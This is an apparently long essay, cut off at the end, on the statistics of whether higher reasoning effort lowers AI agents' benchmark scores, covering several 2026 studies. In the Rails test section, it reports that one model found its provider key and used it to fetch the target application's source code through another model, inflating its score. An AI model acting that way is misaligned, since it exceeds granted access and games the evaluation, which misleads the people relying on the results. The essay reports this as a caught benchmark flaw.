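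Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller presents it for use with large numbers of questions. At 100 tasks, the drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is unlikely to change many conclusions by itself. At 10 or 30 tasks, the loss of coverage can change conclusions, as the ten-task example shows. An exact or Wilson calculation takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation on a small benchmark.

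### What a p-value leaves open

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two settings were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Suppose effort changes the score in 10 of 100 comparisons, and a test detects half of these. At the 5% level, the test will flag those five real differences and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 comparisons in which nothing changed. Almost half of the significant results are then false, although each has a p-value below 0.05. An evaluator who tests many models or settings needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

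A p-value also doesn't measure how large or important a drop is. Wang notes that with enough runs, a difference between 60% and 61% becomes significant. The 5% threshold has no special meaning either. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. From the same data, the approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the threshold, and the exact version gives 0.054, just above it.

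A result that is not significant is compatible with no effect, but it may be equally compatible with a large one. In the ten-task example, an exact 95% interval for the share of discordant tasks that are losses runs from 40% to 100%, or from a slight benefit of higher effort to pure harm. A test on ten tasks has little power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real difference, so a p-value of 0.125 is no evidence that the settings are equal.

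To argue that higher effort does no serious harm, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes drops that large or larger. Suppose a drop of 3 points would matter and the observed drop is 0.5. Intervals from −1 to 2 points and from −6 to 7 points both include zero, so neither result is significant, but only the first rules out a drop of 3 points or more.

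## Single runs on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro

Sun and colleagues report several drops, including GPT-5.6-sol's fall from 76 to 73 tasks. They ran each agent task only once at each setting. A single run doesn't directly measure run noise, but the paired tests still work if we know how many tasks the model lost and gained at the higher setting. The paper gives both counts for GPT-5.6-sol. Readers can work them out for Kimi K3 from other published totals, and Inkling's drop is so large that the counts barely matter.

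### How the study worked

Sun and colleagues tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, consist of questions with a single answer, and the models attempted each question several times. The other two require an agent. The researchers ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus-2 harness, and SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks involve changing real software repositories, with mini-swe-agent. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only the effort setting.

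Cost limited the design, as the benchmark runs alone came to about $7,500 even with one run per agent task and setting. The researchers did not run the four proprietary models at max effort, and they sampled only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 repositories. They ran those tasks in the original version and in a corrected version that removed the repository history, where agents could find and copy the official fix.

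Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In 16 of them, the tests didn't match the instructions, so an agent could fail with a valid solution. On one of these tasks, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair.

The repaired version still has time limits, and in tests of it more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. Sun and colleagues kept the standard limits for the proprietary models but multiplied them by three for GLM-5.2 and Inkling, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model had the same limit at every effort setting, so attempts at slower settings were more likely to run out of time.

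The table shows how many of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks each model solved. A dash marks a setting that the study did not test.

| Model | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 35 | 44 | 47 | 56 | 63 | – |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54 | 58 | 61 | 66 | 66 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 68 | 68 | 76 | 73 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 51 | 57 | 63 | 67 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 52 | – | – | 64 | – | 64 |
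| Inkling | 38 | 28 | 26 | 32 | – | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 69 | – | 72 | – | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58 | 50 | – | 57 | – | 62 |

The table has 27 steps from one tested setting to the next. The score rose on 18, fell on six and stayed the same on three. With this many single-run comparisons, a few small drops would be likely even if more effort never made a model worse.

### GPT-5.6-sol: eight tasks lost and five gained

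At xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks that it had solved at high and solved five that it had failed. The net loss of three tasks is a drop of 3.4 percentage points. The 13 discordant tasks each contribute 1 to the sum of squared differences, so the paired standard error is

√( (13 − 3²/89) / (89 × 88) ) = 0.041,

or 4.1 points. The drop is smaller than its own standard error. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 11.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

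McNemar's exact test agrees: p is 0.58, so this drop is no larger than chance would produce.

This result doesn't show that xhigh is as good as high. With 13 discordant tasks, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 11 to 2, a net loss of nine tasks or 10 points. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a real drop of 3 or even 6 points. Even without evidence that xhigh is worse, a user could sensibly choose high for this kind of work, because xhigh costs more and showed no benefit here.

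The eight lost tasks are also weak evidence about those particular tasks, because such differences may disappear when the tasks are run again. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with two Claude models on 25 hard tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. Claude Opus 5 solved 17 tasks at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh. Between low and xhigh it lost two tasks and gained one, and none of these three differences reappeared in repeat runs. Claude Sonnet 5 gained six tasks and lost one between the same two settings, and three of the six gains reappeared. Of the ten tasks whose results first differed between low and xhigh, six passed at both settings the second time.

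Both noise and moderate real differences would produce this pattern. If a model passes a task 70% of the time at low effort and 40% at xhigh, a second pair of runs will again show a pass at low and a failure at xhigh only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). One repetition can therefore show that a result is unstable, but not that the two pass probabilities are equal.

### Kimi K3: recovering the pairing from published totals

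Kimi K3 solved 69 tasks at low reasoning effort and 65 at max. To test whether this drop is noise, we need to know how many tasks it solved only at low and how many only at max. We can get both counts from the paper's results for a different question.

Sun and colleagues also evaluated a policy that they call naïve laddering: try each task at the lowest reasoning setting, and retry at the highest one if the first attempt fails. They didn't make new runs for this. They combined the runs they already had, so the policy succeeds on exactly those tasks that the model solved at low, at max or at both. For Kimi K3 they report a success rate of 84.3%, which is 75 of 89 tasks. Therefore:

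- tasks solved at low but not at max: 75 − 65 = 10
- tasks solved at max but not at low: 75 − 69 = 6

The other 59 successes occur at both settings. With ten losses and six gains, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.45. The drop and its standard error are both 4.5 points, so the drop is as unremarkable as GPT-5.6-sol's.

This method works for any paper that reports two scores and the share of tasks that at least one of the two settings solved, provided all three figures cover the same tasks. For Kimi K3 they do, since the paper gives 73.0% for max in both the main results and the laddering comparison. For GPT-5.6-sol, the xhigh score is 82.0% in the main results and 83.0% in the laddering comparison. These percentages fit 73 of 89 tasks and 73 of 88, so the laddering comparison apparently leaves out one task. The laddering success rate of 88.6% is then 78 of 88. Of those 88 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol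 lost five between low and xhigh and gained ten or eleven, depending on whether it had solved the missing task at low.

One of the paper's main findings is that laddering matched or beat the highest setting for every model on every benchmark. It could not have done worse, because the policy keeps every success of the highest setting and adds the tasks that only the lowest one solved. For Kimi K3, its advantage over max is the ten lost tasks. Two runs at the same setting would also show this kind of advantage if some tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. The finding is therefore no evidence that high effort harms a model, though the policy may still save money.

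Kimi K3's larger fall, from 72 tasks at high to 65 at max, is harder to assess because the laddering total doesn't involve the high setting. The two scores show only that max lost seven more tasks than it gained. If it lost seven and gained none, p is 0.016. If it lost 24 and gained 17, the most the scores allow, p is about 0.35. The drop is significant at the 5% level only if max gained no more than one task. That would be a little surprising, since max solved six tasks that low had failed, but the averages can't rule it out. Task-by-task results would show how many tasks max gained. Even a p-value just below 0.05 would need some discounting, because this comparison is between the best and worst of three settings.

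Other results give no sign that max effort generally hurts Kimi K3. In the same study, its SWE-Bench Pro score rose between high and max, from 35 to 41 of 44 tasks in the original version and from 23 to 31 in the corrected one. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 210 data-analysis tasks for agents, reports mean scores of 12.5 at low, 22.6 at high and 28.4 at max. If the Terminal-Bench drop is real, it probably comes from something particular to that benchmark or to how the model was run on it.

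The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model in the same family, shouldn't be counted as a second case of Kimi K3's drop, because "high" may have been the lower of the two settings tested. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model scored 59.9 at its default setting and 56.1 at high, with 36 tasks worse at high, 18 better and a p-value of 0.02. But Kimi's developer documentation gives max as the default. If the evaluators left the default unchanged, the result is an ordinary gain from more effort. The usage figures don't settle which setting was higher. The evaluation cost about the same at both, and on one group of tasks the model wrote 26% more at high but made fewer tool calls.

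### Inkling: a drop too large for chance

Inkling solved 28 of the 44 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks with reasoning set to none, and eight at low. Sun and colleagues' results for the model on all their benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, original (of 44) | 28 | 8 | 23 | 27 | 29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (of 44) | 19 | 11 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
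| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (of 89) | 38 | 28 | 26 | 32 | 33 |
| AIME 2026 | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

We can test the first of these drops without knowing which tasks the model solved at each setting. The model lost 20 more tasks than it gained, and it can't have gained more than eight, because it solved only eight at low. Even in the least favourable case, 28 losses and eight gains with no task solved at both settings, the exact p-value is 0.0012. In the most favourable case, 20 losses and no gains, it is about two in a million.

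The drop probably also remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study has 135 comparisons between neighbouring settings across its five sets of results, so a simple correction (dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons) requires a p-value below 0.00037. Inkling's drop meets this threshold if at most five of its eight successes at low effort were on tasks it had failed without reasoning. We'd expect about three if success at one setting were unrelated to success at the other.

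One run per setting is therefore enough to establish a large drop. But the test assumes that chance affects each task independently, and a faulty server could have ruined many of the low-effort runs at once. A problem with a single repository can't be the cause, because the sample has only four tasks from each, so the 20 or more losses must come from at least five repositories.

In separate runs, Inkling fell from 19 solved tasks to 11 on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro sample, and from 38 to 28 on Terminal-Bench, which has different tasks and a different harness. Neither drop is conclusive without matching the results task by task. The p-value lies between 0.008 and 0.20 for the first drop and between 0.002 and 0.27 for the second. Still, a temporary fault is unlikely to have affected the low setting three times without affecting the neighbouring settings. A lasting problem with how the model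 ran at low effort remains possible.

When Inkling worked as an agent, its pass rate fell as reasoning effort rose from none to low. The same step tripled its score on AIME and barely changed it on GPQA.

### What could explain Inkling's drop

Inkling's score dropped when the model went from no reasoning to some reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, every step up from low effort raised its score in both versions. The drop therefore doesn't support the idea that a model that already reasons will do worse with more reasoning. It remains unexplained, and several possible causes fit the published figures.

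One possible explanation is that a model without reasoning compensates by acting more. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls at none and 5.4 at low. Each call lets the agent see the result of a command and correct its course. A model that reasons briefly might plan too much from too little information and then stop early. Two other models also did worse on Terminal-Bench at low than at none. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 58 tasks to 50, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 67 to 51. Claude's drop would have a p-value of about 0.05 under the least favourable pairing and a much smaller one under most others, so it is probably real too. But Claude also scored lower at low than at none on AIME, where Inkling improved greatly, so Claude's and Inkling's drops may have different causes.

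The effort settings may also not have done what their names suggest. Thinking Machines' guide, *Thinking effort*, describes effort as a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. "None" is 0.0 and "low" is 0.3, but other companies' interfaces may translate the names into different numbers. According to the guide, 0.0 only steers the model towards no reasoning and doesn't enforce it. If a request omits the number, Thinking Machines' own software uses 0.9, which is high effort.

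Sun and colleagues reached Inkling through another company, Together AI. If the "none" label did not get from the agent harness to the model, a default of this kind might have applied, and "none" would have scored about the same as high. It did on SWE-Bench Pro, with 28 tasks against 27 for high in the original version and 19 against 20 in the corrected one. This explanation is only a conjecture, and the scores are further apart on Terminal-Bench, at 38 against 32. The AIME scores also show that the label worked on that test. But Weinberger and Hozez give some reason to check. When they sent repeated test prompts to seven open-weight models on Together AI, higher effort settings did not reliably produce more computation, and sometimes produced less.

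The harness may also affect the scores. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling solved 63.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at effort 0.99 in the company's own coding harness, while Sun and colleagues measured 37% at max with Terminus-2. The SWE-Bench Pro scores are much closer. The company reports 54.3% on the public benchmark, and Sun and colleagues measured 54.5% at max on the corrected sample. Whatever lowered Inkling's SWE-Bench Pro score at low effort was therefore gone at max, so a general incompatibility with mini-swe-agent is unlikely.

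The run records could narrow this down without new experiments. If the "none" runs contain about as many reasoning tokens as the "high" runs, the effort label probably never reached the model. If they contain almost no reasoning tokens, the next step is to compare how many commands Inkling issued at each setting and check whether its failed runs at "low" ended with a wrong fix, an invalid command or no attempted fix.

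## Counting drops across many models: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A drop of three tasks in one comparison is weak evidence that more effort hurts, but many such drops could together be strong evidence, even if none is significant alone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, seems to show this pattern. It tested nine models as agents on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. Its abstract lists "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among the surprising results.

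The body of the paper contains a weaker claim, that accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper's results tables, accuracy fell in 17 comparisons, stayed the same in four and rose in 15. It therefore fell in fewer than half of the comparisons, and the average change was a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

### The 36 comparisons

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes two effort settings for each of four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each comparison between settings keeps the model, benchmark and scaffold the same. A scaffold is the part of the harness that gives the model its prompts and tools. HAL used two scaffolds on some benchmarks.

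| Benchmark | Tasks | Lower | Equal | Higher | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web errands) | 33 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2.2 |
| GAIA (questions for assistants with tools) | 165 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +0.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
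| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −12.7 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +9.3 |

Eleven of the 17 drops amount to two tasks or fewer, and only three exceed 10 points. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that cost forced them to rely on single runs "without statistical validation" for most evaluations. Where they ran a configuration more than once, the tables are meant to show its best run, which favours whichever setting had more runs. Princeton's *Key Findings*, from the same group, now recommends repeated runs of identical tasks and notes that larger models often vary more from run to run than smaller ones.

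For two single runs on a 50-task benchmark with pass rates near 50%, the unpaired standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/50), or 10 points. If the two settings' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is still 7 points. A change of 2 or 4 points in one such comparison is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of effort.

### The sign test

The sign test applies the coin-tossing logic of McNemar's test to whole comparisons instead of tasks. It ignores ties and the size of each change. There were 17 drops and 15 gains, and 32 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 86% of the time (two-sided p = 0.86). Counting the four ties as drops would only lower p to 0.41. At least 23 of the 32 untied comparisons would have to be drops for p to fall below 0.05.

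The count of 36 leaves out 12 pairs in the paper's appendix, which come from configurations that HAL had not run for every model. With higher effort, scores rose in six of these pairs, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Across all 48 pairs, scores rose in 21, fell in 20 and stayed the same in seven.

### What a general gain of five points would look like

A result this close to even counts against the common expectation that more effort brings a solid improvement everywhere. Suppose higher effort truly added five points in every comparison, and each comparison had a standard error of 10 points and moved in steps of two points, as on a 50-task benchmark. Higher effort would then score higher in 66% of comparisons, the same in 7% and lower in 27%.

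| True effect in every comparison | Expected lower | Expected equal | Expected higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5 points | 10 | 3 | 24 |
| None | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Loss of 5 points | 24 | 3 | 10 |
| **Observed** | **17** | **4** | **15** |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 37.) If the true gain were five points in every comparison and the comparisons were independent, the probability of 15 or fewer improvements would be about 0.2%. This is far stronger evidence against such a gain than the p-value of 0.86 is for harm. The calculation understates that evidence because five of the nine benchmarks have more than 50 tasks. With their actual sizes, we would expect about 28 improvements from the same gain.

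The sizes of the changes lead to the same conclusion. The mean change is +0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4 if we treat the comparisons as independent. A mean gain or loss of five points is therefore implausible, but a mean gain of one or two points fits the data well.

Effort may still have affected particular models, since a large gain in one result and small losses in others can average out to about zero. The mean depends heavily on one result, o4-mini's rise on USACO from 95 solved problems to 178. Without it, the mean change is a loss of 0.3 points.

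### Comparisons that share tasks and models

The sign test treats the 36 comparisons as independent, but they use only nine sets of tasks and four models. CORE-Bench alone provides six comparisons on the same 45 research papers. If something about those papers makes longer reasoning less useful, the pass rate will tend to fall in all six.

The design effect introduced earlier for repeated attempts also applies here, because each benchmark contributes three or six comparisons. If the outcomes of two comparisons on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the variance of the count would roughly double. The 36 comparisons would then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and a p-value that assumed independence would be too small.

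A simple remedy is to average the changes within each benchmark and then count benchmarks. Higher effort did better on six benchmarks and worse on three, which gives a p-value of 0.51. This accounts for shared tasks but not for shared models. If Claude Opus 4.1 handles long reasoning badly, it will lower eight of the nine averages.

Dependence between comparisons does less to weaken the case against a uniform gain. If the gain were the same everywhere, comparisons that share a benchmark or a model would not be pushed in the same direction by differences in effect. The remaining variation would be mostly run noise, which would be independent across comparisons because each has its own runs.

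### A grading fault behind the two largest drops

The two largest drops of the 36 were on TAU-bench Airline, where Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 56% to 44%. On the same benchmark, o4-mini fell from 22% to 18%. All three comparisons used HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL had graded only 51% of the Generalist's attempts on this benchmark. TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, so HAL recorded these attempts as failures without grading them. Liu used the saved records to grade them under the benchmark's own rule. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist's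 pass rate across nine models rose from 30% to 43%. HAL's maintainers reproduced the fault and now mark the scores as a lower bound.

This matters when comparing effort settings because a higher setting can change how an agent ends a conversation. If Claude Opus 4.1 transferred fewer customers to a human at high effort, more of its attempts would have gone ungraded and its score would have dropped, even if it had served the customers equally well. This is a conjecture, and testing it requires regrading the two settings separately. Until then, the three drops are poor evidence about the effect of reasoning. Without them, the count is 14 drops, four ties and 15 gains, with a mean gain of 1.6 points.

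### What "high" meant for these models

For the Claude models, HAL compared no reasoning with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), the default for "high" in its connecting software. These models account for 24 of the 36 comparisons, so two-thirds of the survey tests whether a modest amount of reasoning helps an agent. Those comparisons don't test whether a model that already reasons gets worse with more, which is the question when choosing between high and max on a current model. Inkling's score on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro also fell between no reasoning and a little.

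The comparisons of o4-mini at low and high effort are more relevant to the question here. At high effort, its score was lower in four comparisons, level in two and higher in six, with a mean gain of 4.1 points. The four largest gains came on tests where o4-mini wrote about 3.5 to 8 times as much text at high effort. On TAU-bench, and on the software issues with the specialised scaffold, it wrote slightly less at high effort, and its score fell by 4 points on each.

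o4-mini did not always score higher when it wrote more. On AssistantBench it wrote six times as much and lost 4.3 points, though with 33 tasks a loss that size could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score also fell on AssistantBench with reasoning turned on, but it wrote less than a third as much, so longer output can't explain the drop. Liu found that HAL had counted the tokens of some runs twice, so small differences in these token counts are unreliable.

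All four models date from 2025, and developers have since changed how they train and control reasoning effort, so HAL's count is a poor guide to how often current models score lower at higher settings. The same statistical problems apply to any survey that collects single runs from many models.

### The Rails test: one drop among nine models

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, September 2026) is a more recent survey that includes models from 2026. It reports results for 11 models on 20 feature requests, or tickets, for Fizzy, an application built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model attempted each ticket three times per setting, for a total of 60 runs per setting. Two of the models already use max effort by default, which leaves nine comparisons between default and max effort.

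| Model | Settings | Passed at default (of 60) | Passed at higher effort (of 60) | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium, max | 0 | 16 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium, max | 21 | 32 | 0.001 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium, max | 6 | 12 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, max | 11 | 17 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high, max | 15 | 19 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high, max | 7 | 10 | 0.21 |
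| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium, high | 17 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.6 | high, xhigh | 9 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high, max | 19 | 19 | 1 |

The p-values apply only to these 20 tickets, and they are estimates because the article gives totals without a full set of results by ticket. The calculation uses an assumed correlation of 0.6 between attempts at the same ticket, which is within the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents on GAIA.

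GPT-6 Astra rose from 35% to 53%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model to fall, from 28% to 23%. Gemini's drop doesn't by itself show that high effort harms the model, because with nine comparisons, at least one drop is likely even if effort helps every model. Under the same assumption about correlation, the difference between settings has a standard error of about five points for a model that passes a quarter of its runs. If higher effort added five points for all nine models, each would still have a 16% chance of showing a drop, and the chance of at least one drop would be 1 − 0.84⁹, or 79%.

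The details of Gemini's drop also suggest noise. Moving from medium to high increased its reasoning per step by only 3%, while OpenAI's models reasoned roughly three to eight times as much per step at max. So little extra reasoning is unlikely to change the results much, and if it changed nothing, a drop would be about as likely as a gain. According to Kryukov and colleagues, the three lost runs were on tickets that Gemini had solved in two of three attempts at medium. If Gemini has a 50% chance of solving a ticket at both settings, then half the time it will succeed in fewer than two of three attempts at high. Gemini did worse on at most three tickets, so a sign test on tickets gives a p-value of at least 0.25.

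Seven models improved and one declined, which gives a p-value of 0.07 on a sign test. The result narrowly misses significance because the test gives Grok's one extra pass the same weight as Luna's 16. When the changes differ this much in size, the individual comparisons are more informative than the number of models that improved or declined.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Testing each comparison separately raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the set. If effort never made a difference, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one, and 36 tests would have an 84% chance.

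The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for Inkling's drop, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, m. A p-value must be below 0.0056 with nine comparisons and below 0.0014 with 36. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it also misses many real effects.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
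2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All the results before it are significant.

With p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, for example, Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.017 and counts only the first as significant. Holm uses thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 and counts all three as significant. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Both methods remain valid when comparisons share tasks or models.

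In the Rails test, Luna's and Astra's gains are significant under Holm's method (Astra's p-value is 0.001, against a threshold of 0.0063), which stops at Muse Spark's (0.014 against 0.0071). Astra's result depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.3, its p-value would be about 0.014, and only Luna's gain would remain significant. Luna's result doesn't depend on that assumption, because the model had no successes at its default setting. An exact test that shuffles the six attempts at each ticket gives a p-value of 0.00003 or less, however the 16 successes are spread across the tickets.

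The count m should include every comparison the evaluator looked at, not only the drops. An evaluator who scans nine models and tests only Gemini, because its pass rate fell, has still made nine comparisons.

Without task-by-task results, the only one of HAL's 36 comparisons certain to meet the Bonferroni threshold is a gain of 83 problems by o4-mini on USACO. Its p-value would be below one in a million even if the model's two sets of solutions overlapped as little as possible. The largest drop, by Claude Opus 4.1 on TAU-bench, has a p-value between 0.001 and about 0.13. It meets the threshold only if the model at high effort solved no task that it had failed without reasoning, and the grading fault would still cast doubt on the result.

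Correcting for many comparisons doesn't protect against errors in the benchmark. In the first Rails sweep, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash went from 7 passes at its default setting to 22 at max, a gain large enough to survive correction under the same assumptions. The run records showed that the model had found the key it used to reach its own provider. In 22 of its 60 runs at max, it used the key to query another model that had web search for Fizzy's source code. Those runs accounted for 14 of its 22 passes at max. After Kryukov and colleagues closed this route, it passed 10 runs at max.

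### FutureSearch's web research tasks

FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, runs Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of 169 web research tasks. The agents search a stored copy of the web, so the pages stay the same between runs. On the June 2026 leaderboard, eight models have scores at both low and high effort. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, not pass rates.

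| Model | Low | High | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 | 0.540 | +0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 | 0.549 | +0.045 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.514 | 0.553 | +0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | 0.478 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.537 | 0.548 | +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.502 | +0.009 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 | 0.481 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.498 | 0.479 | −0.019 |

Six models improved and two declined (sign test, p = 0.29). Each drop is equivalent to about three of the 169 tasks. The leaderboard has no error bars, but an earlier version, FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, gives some idea of how much its scores move. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.531 at low effort in that version and 0.514 in June. FutureSearch does not explain the change, which is about as large as each of the two drops. The change also doubled the model's apparent benefit from high effort, from 0.019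 to 0.039.

FutureSearch had reached a more negative conclusion in February 2026. It reported that three of four top models had "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more" at higher effort (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *Effort is not a difficulty setting*). FutureSearch's explanation was that more deliberation doesn't help when the hard part is finding information. That is plausible for web research, but three models out of four are too few to establish it, and the larger comparison in June somewhat favors the opposite conclusion.

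## Repeated runs: DeepSWE and ReasonBENCH

Most of the drops in pass rate so far come from single runs, which aren't enough to separate a real decline from chance. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from Datacurve, has four runs of every task at each effort setting. ReasonBENCH has ten runs per setting on six sets of shorter problems. On DeepSWE, models do worse on individual tasks at higher effort about as often as they would by chance alone.

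### Lost tasks on DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 software-engineering tasks in 91 open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and never submitted to the repositories, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Agents work without internet access, and a hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves. Every model uses the mini-SWE-agent harness. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* notes that version 1.1 kept the same tasks but updated the environments they run in.

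Sun and colleagues used the published runs to check whether their single-run findings hold across repeated runs. The data cover Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models at five settings from low to max, and GLM-5.2 at high and max. They count a task as solved at a setting if at least one of its four runs passes, so a lost task is one that passed at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Even under this rule, each of the 17 steps between neighbouring settings has at least one lost task.

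Claude Sonnet 5 shows the clearest drop here. Between high and xhigh, it lost 12 tasks and gained seven, so its total fell from 90 to 85. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.36, so two equally good settings would often produce a split this uneven. At the same step, GPT-5.6-sol lost three tasks and gained two (p = 1). GLM-5.2 lost eight tasks between high and max but gained 18 (p = 0.08), which if anything suggests that more effort helped.

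### How many tasks a model loses by chance

Suppose effort makes no difference to a task. The model passes it with probability p at both settings, and each setting gets k independent runs. All k runs at one setting fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of a lost task is

[1 − (1 − p)^k] · (1 − p)^k.

The first factor is the chance of at least one pass at the lower setting, and the second is the chance of no pass at the higher one.

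| Pass probability p | Chance of a loss, one run per setting | Chance of a loss, four runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 24.2% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 0.01% |

Using four runs almost eliminates chance losses on tasks the model usually passes, but makes them more common on tasks it passes less than about 28% of the time. Sun and colleagues call their four-run rule stricter, which is true for failure at the higher setting. The rule is more lenient about success at the lower setting, where one lucky pass in four is enough, so it can increase chance losses overall on a hard benchmark.

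The expected number of losses is the sum of these probabilities over all tasks. If the pass probabilities of the 113 tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of a loss would be 1/6 with one run per setting and 4/45 with four. A model would then lose about 19 tasks by chance with one run and about ten with four, and it would gain as many in each case.

The even spread is an assumption, but it fits Claude Sonnet 5 well. It implies that the model solves about 90 tasks at each setting, and the actual totals were 90 and 85. It also implies about 10 losses and 10 gains, give or take three, and the actual counts were 12 and 7. The estimate doesn't change much under a different assumption. A spread fitted to the model's success rates at xhigh with two tries and with four gives about nine losses.

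This explains a footnote in which Sun and colleagues say that losses persist at "rates comparable to chance". They don't show a calculation, but the formula supports their claim. It also shows why a lost task at every step is no evidence of harm, since two sets of runs at the same setting would usually show some lost tasks too.

The imbalance between losses and gains is more informative than their number. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares two different models on DeepSWE, both at xhigh. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on 22, and they tied on 34. With four runs, a task's score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a little luck can break a tie. Under the same even spread of true pass rates, two identical models would have unequal scores on about 67 of the 113 tasks, so the 79 unequal scores are not much more than noise would produce. But noise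 would rarely produce a split as uneven as 57 to 22 (p ≈ 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 5's split of 12 to 7 shows no such imbalance.

### What happened to the mean pass rate

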